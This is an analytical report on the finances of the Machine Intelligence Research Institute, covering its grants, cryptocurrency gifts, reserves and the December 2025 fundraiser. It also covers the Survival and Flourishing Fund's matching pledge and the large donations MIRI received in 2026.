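In April 2020, MIRI (2020) announced a two-year grant of $7.7 million from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Together with the last $1.06 million of an earlier grant, this gave MIRI $4.38 million a year, about 60% of what it expected to spend in 2020 and 2021. Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, provided $6.24 million of the two-year grant for general support, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2020). The rest was supposed to come from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, but Open Philanthropy ended its partnership with him and other funders paid instead.

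MIRI also received $300,000 from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, half of what it had expected, and $100,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund.

MIRI received much more the next year. MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) describes two gifts of cryptocurrency. An anonymous investor gave tokens that MIRI sold for $15,592,829, and Buterin, who invented the Ethereum blockchain, unexpectedly gave ether worth $4,378,159. The two gifts make up more than three quarters of the contributions on MIRI's 2021 tax return.

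The anonymous donor let MIRI spend at most $2.5 million of the gift in each year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5.6 million from 2025. MIRI mentioned no limit on what the money could be used for, so it could put the later instalments toward governance and communications, although the donor had chosen to support an alignment research institute. The $2.5 million for 2024 equalled 39% of MIRI's spending that year. MIRI has not said what the donor thinks of the new strategy.

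### Living on savings

At the end of 2021, MIRI had net assets (what it owned minus what it owed) of $29.6 million, more than four years of spending at the time. According to the tax returns on ProPublica's page, contributions then fell to $1.6 million in 2022, $1.2 million in 2023 and $0.6 million in 2024. MIRI ran no fundraiser in those years, so the fall is weak evidence of whether donors liked its new direction.

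The audited accounts show how MIRI covered its costs after the change of strategy.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gifts and grants | $1.20M | $0.60M | $2.29M |
| Investment income | $1.54M | $1.42M | $1.79M |
| Other income | $0.24M | $0.05M | $0.50M |
| Expenses | $7.08M | $6.48M | $7.66M |
| Shortfall | $4.10M | $4.42M | $3.07M |
| Net assets at year end | $19.66M | $15.24M | $12.37M |

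Over the three years, MIRI earned more from its investments ($4.75 million) than it received from donors ($4.09 million). It covered the shortfall of $11.6 million, or 55% of its spending, from savings.

New support was weakest in 2024, the governance team's first year. MIRI received $422,338 in grants and $173,568 in contributions, which together would have covered 9% of its expenses. Donors had restricted $310,000 of the grants, apparently to AI Impacts, the only project with restricted money left at the end of the year. The remaining $286,000 in grants and contributions was enough to run MIRI for about 16 days. More than half of MIRI's investment income that year came from a rise in the value of shares it owned, which it can't count on every year. Dividends and interest brought in $619,340.

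### What the reserves were worth

MIRI skipped its planned 2024 fundraiser because it forecast year-end reserves of $16 million, which it credited to the stock market and lower spending than expected. The audited total for cash, investments and other financial assets was $14.97 million. MIRI had underestimated its 2024 spending by about $0.9 million, which could explain most of the gap.

In a note to the 2024 accounts, MIRI subtracts $6.25 million in donor-restricted funds from this total, leaving $8.72 million available within a year, enough for about 16 months at the 2024 rate of spending. But $6.09 million of the restricted money was restricted only by time, and that restriction had ended by the close of 2025. This was almost certainly the last part of the anonymous gift, which MIRI could spend from the start of 2025. The larger total is therefore a better measure of MIRI's reserves, and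 it would have covered slightly less than two years of spending at the rate MIRI reached in 2025.

The time-restricted sum is about $492,000 more than the $5.6 million that MIRI had said would become available in 2025. MIRI records donated investments at their value on the day it receives them, so the difference may be value that the tokens lost before MIRI sold them. Its 2021 tax return shows a loss of $495,133 on sales of assets, almost the same amount.

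### How MIRI set its 2025 target

MIRI aims to keep at least two years of spending in reserve. It told donors that the reserve lets it hire people and start long projects with more confidence, and choose when to raise money.

In its December 2025 appeal, MIRI expected to end the year with $10 million if it raised nothing more. Its median projection for 2026 was $8 million, so the two-year goal gave a fundraising target of:

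2 × $8 million − $10 million = $6 million

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants to wealthy donors, had offered up to $1.6 million in matching money. That left $4.4 million for other donors to give.

MIRI also set a stretch target of $10 million, with $8.4 million to come from donors. It did not show how it had arrived at this figure, but the same calculation works if annual spending rises to $10 million, near the top of MIRI's projections:

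2 × $10 million − $10 million = $10 million

MIRI could have covered its median 2026 budget without raising any money. The fundraiser mattered mainly for 2027 and for how many people MIRI would risk hiring before then.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's match

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $1,607,000 for MIRI, the third-largest recommendation in a round worth $34.3 million. The money comes from Jaan Tallinn, who helped develop Skype and has long donated to MIRI.

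In the fund's "S-Process", evaluators estimate how much good each additional dollar would do at each organisation. Tallinn decides how much to rely on each evaluator, and a program then calculates the grants, which Tallinn can adjust. In 2025, the evaluators worked in three groups, called the Main, Fairness and Freedom Tracks.

The fund introduced matching pledges that year. An applicant could ask for some or all of its money as a pledge, and choose the matching rate and the deadline for raising outside donations. Doing so gave applicants a boost in the calculation, because each dollar from Tallinn would also bring in money from other people. MIRI chose a one-to-one match and a deadline of 31 December 2025. Its pledge of $1,392,000 was the largest in the round.

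The other $215,000 was a "speculation grant", which the fund awards before the evaluators finish. MIRI told donors it would receive the $1.6 million only if they matched it, which seems to conflict with the smaller pledge. But the fund also made $0.88 million of speculation grants conditional on matching. If MIRI's was one of them, both accounts are correct.

Bourgon and Soares, MIRI's chief executive and president, were two of the six Main Track evaluators. Under the fund's usual rules, evaluators declare their conflicts of interest and the group votes on them. An evaluator with a conflict cannot recommend money for the organisation concerned or join the discussion of it, except to answer questions.

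The result gives little reason to suspect favouritism. The Main Track, where Bourgon and Soares were evaluators, recommended only $46,000 for MIRI, while the Freedom Track, which had three evaluators, recommended $1,561,000. Evaluators could discuss applications with one another, so the rules may not have removed every advantage of having two colleagues in the round.

The fund said that evaluators had often crossed the boundaries between tracks, which made the labels less meaningful. The Freedom Track's support therefore does not mean that the evaluators saw MIRI's work as mainly about freedom. The fund's process also favours projects that excite at least one evaluator over those that everyone mildly likes. A simulated evaluator that averaged everyone's views recommended no funding for MIRI, so the grant probably depended on a few strong supporters.

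The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) also lists what the fund would have recommended with a bigger budget. MIRI would get another $30,000 if the budget grew by $5 million and $160,000 if it grew by $15 million. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would get $1.21 million in the larger scenario. The evaluators evidently saw much less value in giving MIRI more than the $1.6 million it had already been promised.

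In the same round the fund recommended $593,000 for Eisenstat's research program, half through MIRI and half through another charity, Ashgro. MIRI's half makes up most of the $306,500 in restricted grants in its 2025 accounts. It adds to MIRI's total income but can't pay for governance work.

### What donors gave in December 2025

By Christmas Eve the fundraiser had brought in $514,853, less than a third of what MIRI needed to claim the full match. Donors gave another $1,287,584 from Christmas Day onward, including $582,427 on 31 December. In January MIRI counted just over $1.6 million in donations, barely enough for the full match. Cheques, employers' contributions and other late payments then raised the total to $1,802,437.

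Including the match, MIRI raised $3.4 million, or 57% of its $6 million target. Without the match, donors gave 41% of the $4.4 million MIRI had asked them for. MIRI still called it the largest fundraiser in its history, and suggested that falling cryptocurrency prices might have reduced donations.

About 350 donors took part. The true number is probably higher, because MIRI counts all anonymous donors as one. The 155 donors who had given before provided 62% of the money, an average of about $7,200 each. The 195 new donors gave an average of about $3,500 each.

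MIRI had questioned whether its earlier funders would support the new strategy, and it got a partial answer from the fundraiser. More than 150 of them gave a total of $1.1 million, more than all the gifts and grants MIRI received in 2024. But MIRI did not say how many past donors did not give. If donors gave as much every year, fundraisers would cover less than a quarter of an $8 million budget, or somewhat over 40% with a similar annual match.

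### Two large gifts in 2026

In January 2026 an anonymous donor offered MIRI $2.9 million to complete its fundraiser, which by MIRI's count was then about $2.8 million short of its target. The donor is probably the "different anonymous Ethereum cryptocurrency investor in 2026" listed among the major contributors in MIRI's *Transparency and Financials*. Moskovitz's $10 million came shortly afterwards.

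The table shows how much each source contributed during the fundraiser and in early 2026, and how long the money would last if MIRI spent $8 million a year.

| Source | Amount | Share | Spending covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz | $10M | 61% | 15 months |
| Anonymous donor | $2.9M | 18% | 4 months |
| About 350 fundraiser donors | $1.80M | 11% | 3 months |
| Jaan Tallinn, through the fund's match | $1.61M | 10% | 2 months |
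| Total | $16.3M | 100% | 24 months |

Three people thus provided almost nine tenths of the money. MIRI had also depended on a few donors before, getting most of its earlier reserves from Open Philanthropy and two cryptocurrency investors. Moskovitz, the largest donor to the new strategy, had already helped to pay for the old one, since his money funded the Open Philanthropy grant. MIRI did not give Moskovitz's reasons for the gift. Its list of major contributors includes Open Philanthropy but does not name Moskovitz separately.

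MIRI's audited financial assets at the end of 2025 were $12.15 million, or $11.95 million without restricted funds. This fits its forecast of $10 million plus the fundraiser's donations. The total probably includes little of the match, since MIRI recorded only $2.29 million in gifts and grants in 2025.

The match and the anonymous gift would bring the reserves to about $16.5 million, just above the two-year goal. Moskovitz's gift raises the total to about $26.5 million, enough for 3.3 years at $8 million a year or 2.6 years at $10 million. MIRI wrote that the new money had "roughly tripled" its reserves, but the total is closer to 2.6 times the $10 million it had expected to hold without a fundraiser.

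These figures leave out spending during 2026. If MIRI spent $8 million that year and received nothing else, it would start 2027 with about $18.5 million, enough for more than two years at that rate. If it spent $10 million and planned to continue at that rate, it would have about $16.5 million, $3.5 million short of its goal.

By early November 2026, MIRI had not announced a year-end fundraiser in its updates. It launched the previous one in December, so it could still hold another. But under its two-year rule, MIRI has no pressing reason to do so unless it has grown quickly.

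### Whether any of the money is for governance

The fund recommended general support for MIRI, and MIRI mentioned no conditions on either of the large gifts in 2026. The restricted funds in its accounts at the end of 2024 and 2025 were for AI Impacts, for Eisenstat's program, or from the anonymous 2021 gift, which was restricted for use in later years.

The accounts would not show every earmarked gift, because MIRI would record a gift for the governance team as unrestricted if it spent the money within the same year. The grants for AI Impacts and Eisenstat show that MIRI accepts money for particular projects, so a donor could presumably ask to fund only the governance team.

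Without such a condition, MIRI decides how much the team gets. MIRI plans to publish its 2026 accounts in late 2027, and they should show whether any restricted money from that year remained unspent.
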